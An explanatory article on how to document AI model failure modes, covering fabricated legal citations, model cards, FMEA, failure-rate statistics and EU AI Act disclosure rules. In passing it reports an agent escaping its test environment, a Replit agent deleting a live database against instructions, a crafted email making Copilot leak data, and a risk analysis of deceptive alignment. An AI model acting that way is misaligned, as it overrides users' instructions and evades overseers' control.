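# Documenting how AI models fail, including on out-of-distribution inputs

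## What is a failure mode, and which documents record it?

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong under describable conditions. Reliability engineers have long used the term for machines and their parts. Developers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for trained models, especially large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These models generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text they receive. People who build products on a model, or act on its output, need to know its failure modes in advance. Developers who record them do so in model cards, system cards and instructions for use.

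A personal-injury suit against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court is a well-documented example. In March 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers filed a submission citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order that June, *Mata v. Avianca*, closely examined one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". The decision had a plausible title, a panel of real judges and a citation in the right format. But its docket number belonged to a different case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. Several precedents cited in the invented opinion did not exist either.

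### Failure case, failure mode, limitation, hazard, incident

The *Varghese* citation is a failure case, a single input on which a model's output is wrong or unacceptable by a stated criterion. A failure mode is a pattern of such cases that occur under similar conditions and go wrong in the same way. In *PROBELLM*, a paper on finding these patterns automatically, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that the pattern must capture how the model fails, not merely what the input is about. By that test, "mistakes about aviation law" is only a topic, while "when asked for precedent to support an argument, the model cites a nonexistent decision in the correct format" is a failure mode that could occur in any area of law.

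This failure mode has recurred many times. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated material, sorted into fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresentations of real authorities. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had logged 2,334 cases by November 2026. The problem also affects scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

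A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated number of trials drawn in a stated way, so neither figure is a failure rate. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and he largely credits better models and tools. He may well be right, but his counts leave out the AI-drafted filings that caused no trouble in the same months, and more careful checking by lawyers would also lower the counts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

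How finely to divide failures into modes depends partly on what the reader will do about them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, sorts legal errors by how they can be caught. An automated lookup catches a fake citation, but someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it does not support the point it is cited for. The lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier rulings, to find out that a later court has overturned a decision. Catching a concession that hurts the client takes a colleague who knows the client and the case. A single label such as "hallucination" would hide these differences from the person checking the work.

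A limitation is something the model cannot do. For example, a language model with no connection to a case-law database cannot look up whether a decision exists. That helps to explain the invented citations, but a model with the same limitation could also say that it was unable to confirm any precedent, which would not be a failure. Some limitations are easy to state. In *What's documented in AI?*, a study of 32,111 model cards, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that developers noted limitations such as a maximum input of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reader can plan around a fixed limit more easily than around an error that appears only on some requests.

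A hazard is a harm that could happen. Castel listed several: a client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and a future litigant may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. An incident is a harm that has happened, such as the time the airline's lawyers and the court in *Mata* spent searching for decisions that nobody could find. Westlaw and Lexis, the two major American legal research services, also loaded the full text of the fake opinion into their databases, with hyperlinks, after Castel attached it to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, they removed it within a few days.

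The public AI Incident Database (2026) collects records of such events. In incident 1572, a court-appointed lawyer drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, for *United States v. Farris*, an appeal over a criminal sentence. The record lists an alleged developer, a deployer and those harmed, including the defendant, John Farris. According to a summary on the database's *United States Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit* page, the court appointed new counsel and restarted the briefing.

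Whether a model's error becomes an incident depends partly on how people handle it. One of the lawyers in *Mata* looked for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and relied on it before the court anyway. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and failed to verify it. Incident records are therefore good evidence that a failure mode can do damage, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the model makes errors.

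### Wrong by what standard?

Calling an output a failure requires a criterion, and Huang and colleagues include one in their definition. Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, y*(x) a reference answer, and V a verifier, a procedure that returns 1 if it accepts the output as correct and 0 otherwise. Then x is a failure case exactly when V(f(x), y*(x)) = 0. Changing the verifier may therefore change the set of failures even if the model stays the same.

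For a law firm the criterion is fairly settled. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". *Varghese* does not exist, so no lawyer can use it. But a novelist who asks the same model for a ruling to use in a courtroom scene wants an invented case. A real one might be worse, since it would tie made-up events to actual people. The novelist could still fault *Varghese* for being inconsistent. Castel noted that it opens with a claim for one man's wrongful death and then describes another man who missed his flight because of overbooking.

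Criteria can also conflict within a single profession. According to LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*, a notice from a Kentucky malpractice insurer, *Farris* involved false quotations attributed to real cases. A tool that checks only whether a case exists would have passed those citations, but the court treated the false quotations as misrepresentation.

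Two parties may also agree on what counts as an error but disagree about which errors matter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a surveillance system. Its operators may worry most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance may worry most about those it wrongly flags. The paper recommends reporting every error rate and explaining which ones the developers prioritized and why.

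### The same model in two products

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A lawyer or a novelist uses a system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the product's maker adds to each conversation), search tools, settings and safeguards. The exact combination, including the model version, is the configuration. Changing any part of it can change which failures occur, so a failure description that names only the model omits some of the conditions under which the failure occurred.

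Suppose two legal products use the same language model. The first is a plain chat window, and the second searches an archive of court decisions and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. Free Law Project offers a connector of this sort. With it, Hicks writes, an assistant "looks up real cases instead of guessing". The product with the archive should produce fewer nonexistent cases, but the model still writes the summaries and can misquote the decisions it receives.

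*Mata* and *Farris* fit that expectation: a general chatbot invented whole decisions in 2023, and a legal research tool later misquoted real ones. But these are two anecdotes about different products at different dates, and Charlotin also lists an April 2026 decision in which a lawyer using CoCounsel had cited a fabricated case. Varun Magesh and colleagues measured the problem more systematically in a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates apply to the versions they tested.

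Products can also differ in what happens after the model produces an output. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card's intended uses include supporting human moderators, but it rules out fully automated moderation. A wrong flag takes a moment of a moderator's time if someone reviews it, but removes an innocent person's comment if deletion is automatic. An early version of the classifier performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", so the choice of product would have mattered most to particular groups of people.

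### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019. They were reacting to a series of problems discovered only after products were in use, such as commercial face recognition systems making far more errors on darker-skinned women. They wanted a record for models similar to the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under different test conditions. It would be one to two pages long, in nine sections. One of their two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows where a reader would find information about failures.

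| Section of the card | What a reader can learn about failures, in the smile detector's case |
|---|---|
| Model details | The version to which any known fault belongs |
| Intended use | Uses to avoid: the detector is unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Conditions that may affect accuracy, such as age, skin type, camera and lighting |
| Metrics | Which errors the developers counted, and at what decision threshold |
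| Evaluation data | The photographs used for testing, from a public collection of celebrity faces |
| Training data | The photographs used for training, from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by group: older men are wrongly labelled as smiling unusually often |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and who might bear them; the sample notes only that the faces belong to public figures |
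| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing: no results by race or skin type |

The card has no section devoted to failures, so readers have to work out when the detector goes wrong from the uses to avoid, the factors, the group results and the caveats. Google's *Explore a model card*, an undated outline of the format, makes known limitations easier to find by putting them in the same section as intended usage. In Liang and colleagues' sample, collected in 2022 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 17.4% of cards had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

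A system card is a longer report, mostly on safety testing, that an AI laboratory publishes with a major model. Instructions for use come with a particular product and are written for the organisation or person who will operate it. They are the natural place for warnings that depend on the product's tools and settings, which the underlying model's developer may never have seen.

The card's two sections on data cover training data and test data, which the card calls evaluation data. Training data are the examples a developer's software uses to adjust the model, and test data are examples held back from training to measure how well the result works. For the smile detector, both came from the same collection of celebrity photographs, so its test results measure only how well it works on photographs of that kind. If someone then uses it on dim phone pictures of children, the inputs differ from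 those in training and testing, which is called a distribution shift. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those of a stated reference distribution, though for a large language model it is hard to say what the reference should be.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way to test for such shifts. If a model is trained for a workplace whose staff are much alike, they advise testing it on one group that matches the staff and another that may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly, because routine testing can miss serious faults.

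### Who reads failure descriptions

Integrators, the companies and programmers who build products on someone else's model, decide whether the model suits their purpose and which safeguards to add. A maker of legal software who knows that models invent citations can have the software look up each citation before the customer sees it. Users decide what to check by hand. The lawyer who had consulted ChatGPT in *Mata* told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up". His statement supports warning users, but warnings don't always work, since other lawyers kept filing invented citations for three years after his case made the danger famous.

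Regulators decide what to permit and require, and courts do the same for filings, as Florida's did. Researchers choose which failures to investigate or repair, and need enough detail to tell whether a new version still has an old fault. The toxicity classifier's card, for instance, shows results for versions 1 and 5 side by side, and version 5's results are much more even across the identity terms.

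Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would also read the cards and use them to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than those people. Farris was one of the people affected by a model. His lawyer chose the tool and skipped the checking, and Farris's appeal had to begin again.

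## What should each entry in a failure-mode description contain?

A warning such as "may produce inaccurate information" is true of every language model, so a company could not use it to choose between two models. It also would not have helped the lawyers in *Mata* decide which part of ChatGPT's answer to check.

Each entry in a model's documentation describes one failure mode. A useful entry gives the configuration, the conditions that trigger the failure, the observed behaviour, the boundary where the failure stops, its rate, its severity and whether it is silent. It also gives the suspected cause, any mitigation and what remains after it, the source of the evidence, the date, the changes that would void the entry, and what nobody has tested. This is a lot to ask of a developer, but omitting each one leads readers into a different mistake. Reliability engineers have long used most of these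 fields.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers compile records of this kind through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works out how each part of a product or process could fail, why, and with what result. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from VDA QMC, the German car industry's quality centre, divides the work into seven steps. The team sets the limits of the analysis, breaks the product or process into parts, and lists what each part should do. It then links each possible failure to its causes and effects, and rates the risk. Finally, it chooses countermeasures, assigns each one a responsible person and a deadline, and writes up the results, including whether the countermeasures worked.

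*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies the method to a simplified hospital process in which a scanner produces an image, a model marks possible tumours, and a physician interprets the result. Each cause of failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D.

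A hardware failure scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and obvious. A model that reacts erratically to small variations in the image scores 8 × 3 × 10 = 240, because it could miss a tumour without anyone noticing. The team would therefore deal with the erratic model first. Mercolli and colleagues made up these scores for illustration and warn that real scores are often subjective too.

The detection score (D) depends on how the model is used as well as on the model itself. If physicians also examine the image themselves, a wrong output leads to wrong treatment only when they miss the error too, so the team can lower D even though the model is no more reliable.

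The risk priority number is weak because it multiplies the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose a hospital's model very occasionally omits a fatal drug interaction, which pharmacists usually catch (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 3). It also regularly misaligns a column in its reports (severity 3, occurrence 5, detection 4). Both products are 60, so a possible death gets the same priority as a badly formatted table. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) attributes such results to treating ranks as quantities, when a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad.

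Carmakers long had a partial remedy, which was to require attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019 the American and German industry bodies replaced the number with tables of "action priority", as AIAG (2019), the American body, announced. A team looks up its three scores in the tables to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?* SAE International, an engineering society, also introduced the method in its FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021).

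The version of FMEA that ranks failures is still uncommon in AI or new to it, according to *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025). Occurrence is especially hard to fill in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample analysis of "deceptive alignment", in which a model learns during training to trick its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero". That may be as precise as anyone can honestly be, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

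When a failure's rate is known, converting it to a score loses information. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, every failure more frequent than 5% gets the top occurrence score, so the 17% and 33% rates that Magesh's team measured in legal research tools would both get a 10. For a language model, it makes more sense to publish the rate itself and the severity side by side, without multiplying them.

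### How Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the method

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, do without the three scores. Their version of the FMEA table lists each failure mode with its typical causes, the signals that reveal it, the controls that limit it, and the level at which it arises. They distinguish four levels:

| Level | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a supporting service | A model invents a citation |
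| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of planning, acting and checking | An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, skips a validation step |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The limits on what the agent may do | An agent makes a change that nobody authorised |
| 4. Network and governance | Coordination among agents, or human oversight of them | A crucial fact disappears as agents pass summaries to one another |

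One incident can involve all four levels. In one example from cybersecurity testing, an agent finds a way out of its isolated test environment, continues past the intended limits and affects real systems, which also exposes weak oversight of the test. Recording which levels were involved helps direct the repair, because a more accurate model would not fix permissions that are too broad.

Pan and colleagues also hold that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, tasks, inputs and settings that the evidence covers. For example, a developer might claim that a model gives false citations in 6% of its answers. Without a definition of failure, readers can't tell whether a misquoted real case counts as a false citation. Without an operating envelope, someone may apply the figure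 to French law when all the questions concerned American law. Without the evidence, readers can't tell whether the figure comes from 6 failures in 100 trials or 600 in 10,000.

Under their definition, a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning still counts as a failure, while a system that notices its reasoning is unsupported and declines to answer has succeeded. The rule about declining is easy to apply, but judging the reasoning is much harder because, as they acknowledge, a system may make up a fluent written explanation after the fact.

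Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars drove far more. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.083 events per 1,000 miles, about one-seventh of Zoox's 0.593. For an AI agent, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of work or the number of tool calls.

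Like Charlotin's counts of court decisions, incident stories usually lack such a denominator, so Pan and colleagues use them only to identify causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathers 487 public records of incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents. Someone suffered real harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, but this does not mean that agents cause harm 24% of the time. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 92 of 110 records of attacks observed in the wild and in only 3 of 86 research demonstrations, so adding more demonstrations would lower the percentage even if agents were no safer.

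### Configuration, conditions, behaviour and boundary

If an entry omits the configuration, users can't tell whether it applies to their product, and developers may be unable to reproduce the fault. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms and template proposals for reporting faults in AI systems. Developers told them that to repair a fault they need the model's name, its version, and the route by which the user reached it, such as a website or another company's product. Of these three, most of the forms had a dedicated field only for the name.

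Each entry should state the conditions that trigger the failure, so that readers can avoid or reproduce it. These conditions may have nothing to do with what the user typed. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues failures in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several model providers. One gateway maintained the continuity of conversations almost perfectly with five simultaneous sessions, but its success rate fell to about 28% with 100, because fragments of other people's conversations were getting into the history that the model received. A record of the affected prompts alone would not be enough to reproduce this failure, since it would not appear when they were tried one at a time.

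Each entry should describe the observed behaviour specifically enough for readers to recognise it, and include a criterion for failure and what the model should have done instead. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which classifies errors by AI meeting assistants, uses categories such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker and presenting a tentative decision as final. These are more useful than a label such as "inaccurate summary" because each error calls for a different check.

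A boundary marks where the failure stops or becomes rare. Without it, some readers will give up on a model for tasks it does well, and others will guess that their own task is safe. To find the boundary, testers have to record both failures and successes under similar conditions. Pandey and Singh's two measurements place the boundary of their failure somewhere between five and 100 simultaneous sessions. Developers easily overlook this field. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms on severity, prevalence, steps to reproduce and many other categories, none of which covers where a fault stops.

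### The failure rate and its interval

Each entry should give the number of trials behind a failure rate, because 6% could mean 3 failures in 50 trials or 36 in 600. It should also explain how the testers chose the trials. *Evaluation-as-Search*, for example, collected 1,049 errors with a method that looks for them. Fabricated or over-specified action items made up 15.8% of the errors found in GPT-5.2-chat and 8.3% of those in GPT-4.1. Those are shares of the errors found, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2-chat invents action items more often in ordinary use.

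Even with well-chosen trials, chance affects the count. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval for an observed failure rate p̂ in n trials is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which works poorly in small tests. For 3 failures in 50 trials, it runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests in which the true rate was known. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals captured it only 92.5% of the time.

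They recommend either a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 36 failures in 600 trials, p̂ is 0.06. The part in square brackets comes to 0.0632 ± 0.0193, and dividing by 1.0064 gives an interval of about 4.4% to 8.2%. For 3 failures in 50 trials, the observed rate is also 6%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. A company that could tolerate a failure rate of 10% would have good reason to go ahead after the larger test, but after the smaller one the true rate could plausibly still be above 10%.

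The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. Suppose testers put 100 questions to a model six times each, and it fails on the same six questions every time. That makes 36 failures in 600 trials, but the trials cover only 100 different questions. Six failures in 100 give an interval of 2.8% to 12.5%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, had this problem with repeated trials on shared prompts. Treating related trials as groups widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

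The interval also depends on every pass or fail judgement being correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) examines tests marked by another language model. A marker that often agrees with people can still err consistently in one direction, and in one of Arawjo's demonstrations a real marking model with "substantial agreement" would have produced a false finding. Arawjo recommends having people mark a sample of the same outputs, using it to estimate the marking model's bias, and correcting the result. An entry should therefore state who or what did the marking. Papers on AI benchmarks rarely take such care. In a review of more than 400 of them that Arawjo cites, only 16% reported any statistics.

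### Severity and silence

Each entry should state the failure's severity, because readers who see only its frequency will worry most about the most common failures. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, point out that a system with 87% average accuracy may handle routine cases well and fail on the complex ones, which carry most of the risk. They adapted four severity levels from a US military safety standard and assigned a response to each. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing. A critical failure requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Marginal failures get periodic checks, and software handles negligible ones.

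In a test on an early-stage system for auditing financial documents, using synthetic data with planted errors, the scheme classed 10,210 findings as marginal and 243 as critical, so people had to investigate only 243 findings instead of all 10,453. This reduction is only as reliable as the rules that assign the severity levels, which the team wrote for this system. Severity also depends on how the system is used, so an entry may need more than one level.

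An entry should specify whether the failure is silent, meaning that the output gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. Otherwise, users may assume that they will notice the failure when it happens. Pandey and Singh use "silent" for failures that standard monitoring software misses. In one failure they describe, a gateway merged the instructions for two separate tool calls into one garbled string. Nothing looked wrong until the next turn of the conversation, when an error message led developers to suspect the network. The entry should therefore also specify who or what would miss the failure, since users may notice a fault that monitoring software misses, or the other way round.

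A failure is still silent if its only warning is a general disclaimer. A notice like "check important information" that appears under every answer can't help anyone tell the wrong answers from the correct ones.

### When nobody knows the cause

If developers record the cause of a failure, they can look for a repair, and users can guess which other tasks might be affected. But presenting an uncertain cause as fact may lead to the wrong repair, so the entry should include how confident the developer is in the cause and why.

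Pandey and Singh set a much higher standard, admitting a failure to their catalogue only if it met three criteria. The report had to describe a particular failure under identifiable conditions. It had to have a lasting link to a primary source, such as a bug report, so that its origin could be independently verified. And it had to be possible to establish the sequence of events that produced the failure. Only five entries qualified, and the row for model behaviour stayed empty.

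A language model's behaviour can meet the first criterion. "The model cites nonexistent decisions when a user asks for supporting precedent" would pass, while "the model got worse" would not. The behaviour can also meet the second if the testers save the prompts, outputs and configuration where others can inspect them. That record will still exist after the developer withdraws that version, though outsiders may be unable to rerun the test.

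The third criterion is the obstacle because Pandey and Singh confirmed mechanisms by tracing them through program code, and no line of code makes a language model invent a legal case. Researchers can sometimes identify internal processes that contribute to a behaviour, but few failure modes have an explanation as complete as a software bug's. Pandey and Singh call their empty row a legitimate finding about how hard such failures are to document. The row is also empty partly because they searched the bug reports of gateway projects, where few people would report a model's legal errors.

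The third criterion, if applied strictly to language models, would exclude some of the failures that users most need to know about, including the one in *Mata*. A more workable requirement is that the failure recurs at a measured rate under stated conditions, and that changing those conditions changes the rate as predicted. For example, if a model invents far fewer court decisions when it is given the real ones, that supports the idea that it invents them to fill gaps in its knowledge, though it doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the model.

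### Mitigation, evidence, date and gaps

An entry that lists a mitigation should also list the failures that remain after it, because readers otherwise tend to assume the problem is solved. The developer should repeat the original test with the mitigation in place and report the new rate. The developer should also record whether the measure prevents the failure or helps someone catch it, because a human check works only as long as people keep doing it. In Mercolli and colleagues' example, the physicians protect the patient only if they examine the image.

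Each entry should say where its evidence comes from, so that readers can judge how far to rely on it. Kumar and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Both cases should be recorded, but in a way that keeps readers from mistaking a demonstrated weakness for actual harm, or the reverse. The entry should also say whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

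A date alone is of limited use, because an entry's age doesn't reliably show whether it still holds. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest the affected parts, since the earlier evidence may no longer apply. An entry should therefore list in advance the changes that would invalidate it, though keeping it current after release is a separate job.

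Readers easily mistake a gap in testing for a sign of safety. If an entry covers English and doesn't mention Spanish, a Spanish-speaking user can't tell whether the model passed in Spanish or wasn't tested in it. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as missing when the source doesn't establish the answer, and they don't treat a missing link to a known vulnerability as evidence that there is none. A developer can't list everything it left untested, but it can name the gaps its likely users would run into first.

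### A worked entry

The following example is invented, including the product, the model and all the numbers. Casewright is a legal assistant built on a language model called Harrow 3. Its documentation used to warn that it "may produce inaccurate information", and the entry below replaces part of that warning.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Cites nonexistent court decisions in support of an argument |
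| Configuration | Harrow 3, version of 2 September 2026, in Casewright's chat window; system prompt 12; default settings; case search off |
| Triggering conditions | The user asks for precedent to support a stated position on US state law |
| Observed behaviour | At least one decision in the answer does not exist, though its citation has the correct format. The model should cite real decisions or admit that it has none |
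| Boundary | Much rarer when the user pastes the relevant decisions into the request: 3 failures in 200 trials (1.5%, interval 0.5% to 4.3%) |
| Failure rate | 36 failures in 600 trials (6.0%, 95% Wilson interval 4.4% to 8.2%) |
| Severity | Critical in a court filing; marginal in early research that a lawyer will check |
| Silent? | Yes, to the user: real and invented citations look alike. A lookup in a case database reveals most of them |
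| Suspected cause | The model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. Moderate confidence: supplying the decisions lowers the rate, but nobody has examined the model's internal processes |
| Mitigation and what remains | With case search and automatic citation lookup on, 4 failures in 600 trials (0.7%, interval 0.3% to 1.7%). In those four, the invented case carried a real case's citation number. The lookup does not detect real cases that fail to support the argument |
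| Source of evidence | Casewright's own test of 600 different requests, a random sample of customers' requests of this type in July 2026, with one answer to each. Two law librarians checked every citation. Prompts and answers are available to outside reviewers |
| Date and validity | 9 September 2026; void after any change to the model, system prompt, settings or search tool |
| Not tested | Federal and foreign law, languages other than English, follow-up questions, users who insist on an answer |

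The full record should explain some of the choices behind the 6%. Casewright counted answers, so an answer with three invented cases is one failure. If the 600 answers contained 2,400 citations and 50 were false, the rate per citation would be about 2.1%, which is equally correct but makes the model look much better. Suppose the model also declined to cite anything in 48 answers, which the test counted as passes, following Pan and colleagues' rule. Among the 552 answers that did cite something, the failure rate would be 6.5%. The record should include the number of refusals, because a model that refused every request would have a failure rate of 0%.

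If a lawyer makes ten such requests in a day and failures are independent, the chance of receiving at least one invented case is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Turning on case search and citation lookup would lower that chance to roughly 6%.

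## What must developers disclose about failures, and what do they publish?

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law to requiring the 13 fields in Casewright's entry, though it covers only some of the fields and only some developers. It requires the most from companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes, and less from the laboratories whose language models many of those companies use.

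### High-risk products in the EU

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The developer of a high-risk system must give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy it. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 13*, these instructions must state the system's accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must report how well the system works for specific groups of people and give specifications for the input data.

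These requirements cover the conditions of a failure, part of its severity, and some out-of-distribution inputs, though they don't use that term. For example, if a system was trained on well-lit photographs, dim ones are a foreseeable circumstance that may affect its accuracy. But a developer could arguably comply by giving one overall accuracy figure and naming poor lighting as a problem, without measuring how many more errors occur in dim light. The article doesn't require the developer to find where a failure stops, say whether users would notice it, or list what nobody tested.

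The duty also depends on who uses the product. Annex III includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret the law. Casewright would invent the same cases for a court preparing a judgment as for a law firm drafting a brief, but it would probably be high-risk only if the court used it.

Developers of high-risk systems must also keep a technical file for the authorities. As of May 2026, the European Commission's *Annex IV* required this file to include limitations in performance, "foreseeable unintended outcomes", the system's version, a description of changes over its lifetime, and signed and dated test reports. A failure would be easier to trace to a particular version with this file than with the instructions for use, but the file goes to regulators and not to the people operating the system.

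None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty to supply instructions now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

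One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how detailed a description of limitations has to be.

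### General-purpose models and the EU's documentation form

The developer of Harrow 3, the fictional language model inside Casewright, would come under a different part of the Act. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible a year later. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give integrators enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The list of minimum contents that the article refers to has no item on describing failures, although the quoted wording seems to require it.

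The list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and information about its training and test data. The only performance limits it covers are technical, such as the maximum length of an input. A developer must also meet the article's general requirement, and supplying only the listed items would not satisfy it. But a company's compliance staff will naturally work from the list.

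artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the equivalent list for documents that regulators can request. Limitations appear only in its second section, for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to affect public safety or society as a whole. Even there, the developer has to describe its "methodology on the identification of limitations" along with its evaluation results. The annex leaves open what a description of any single limitation should look like.

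To help developers comply, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Its *Model Documentation Form* has no field for failure modes, known limitations, evaluation results or behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs. A few fields could still give a reader some clues:

| Field | What it might reveal about failures | Meant for integrators? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Uses that the developer restricts or prohibits, if it chooses to list those instead of the intended ones | Yes |
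| Systems into which the model can be integrated | Systems into which it should not be integrated, again as an alternative | Yes |
| Maximum input size | A fixed technical limit | Yes |
| Scope of the training and test data | Languages, regions and subjects covered, and so which inputs may be unfamiliar | No |
| Measures to detect biases | How the developer looked for bias in the training data, though not in the outputs | No |

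A description of the data's scope would be the most useful clue to out-of-distribution failures, but under the form, only regulators receive it. A company planning a product for French lawyers, for example, would want to know if nearly all the legal texts in a model's training and test data were American. The form has a field for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, but no field for any kind of error rate.

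Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the Code promise to give integrators, on request, further information they need to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days. This works best for an integrator who already suspects a problem. Casewright's programmers could ask how often Harrow 3 invents court decisions, but nothing in the form would prompt them to ask. Signatories must also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, which could help establish what a developer had recorded and when.

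The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out more demanding rules for models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report includes the model's versions, its system prompt, the results of relevant tests and the limitations of each safety measure. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if, for example, the model gets new tools, a serious incident occurs, or new evidence undermines the tests. These requirements closely match the configuration, mitigation and validity fields in a good entry.

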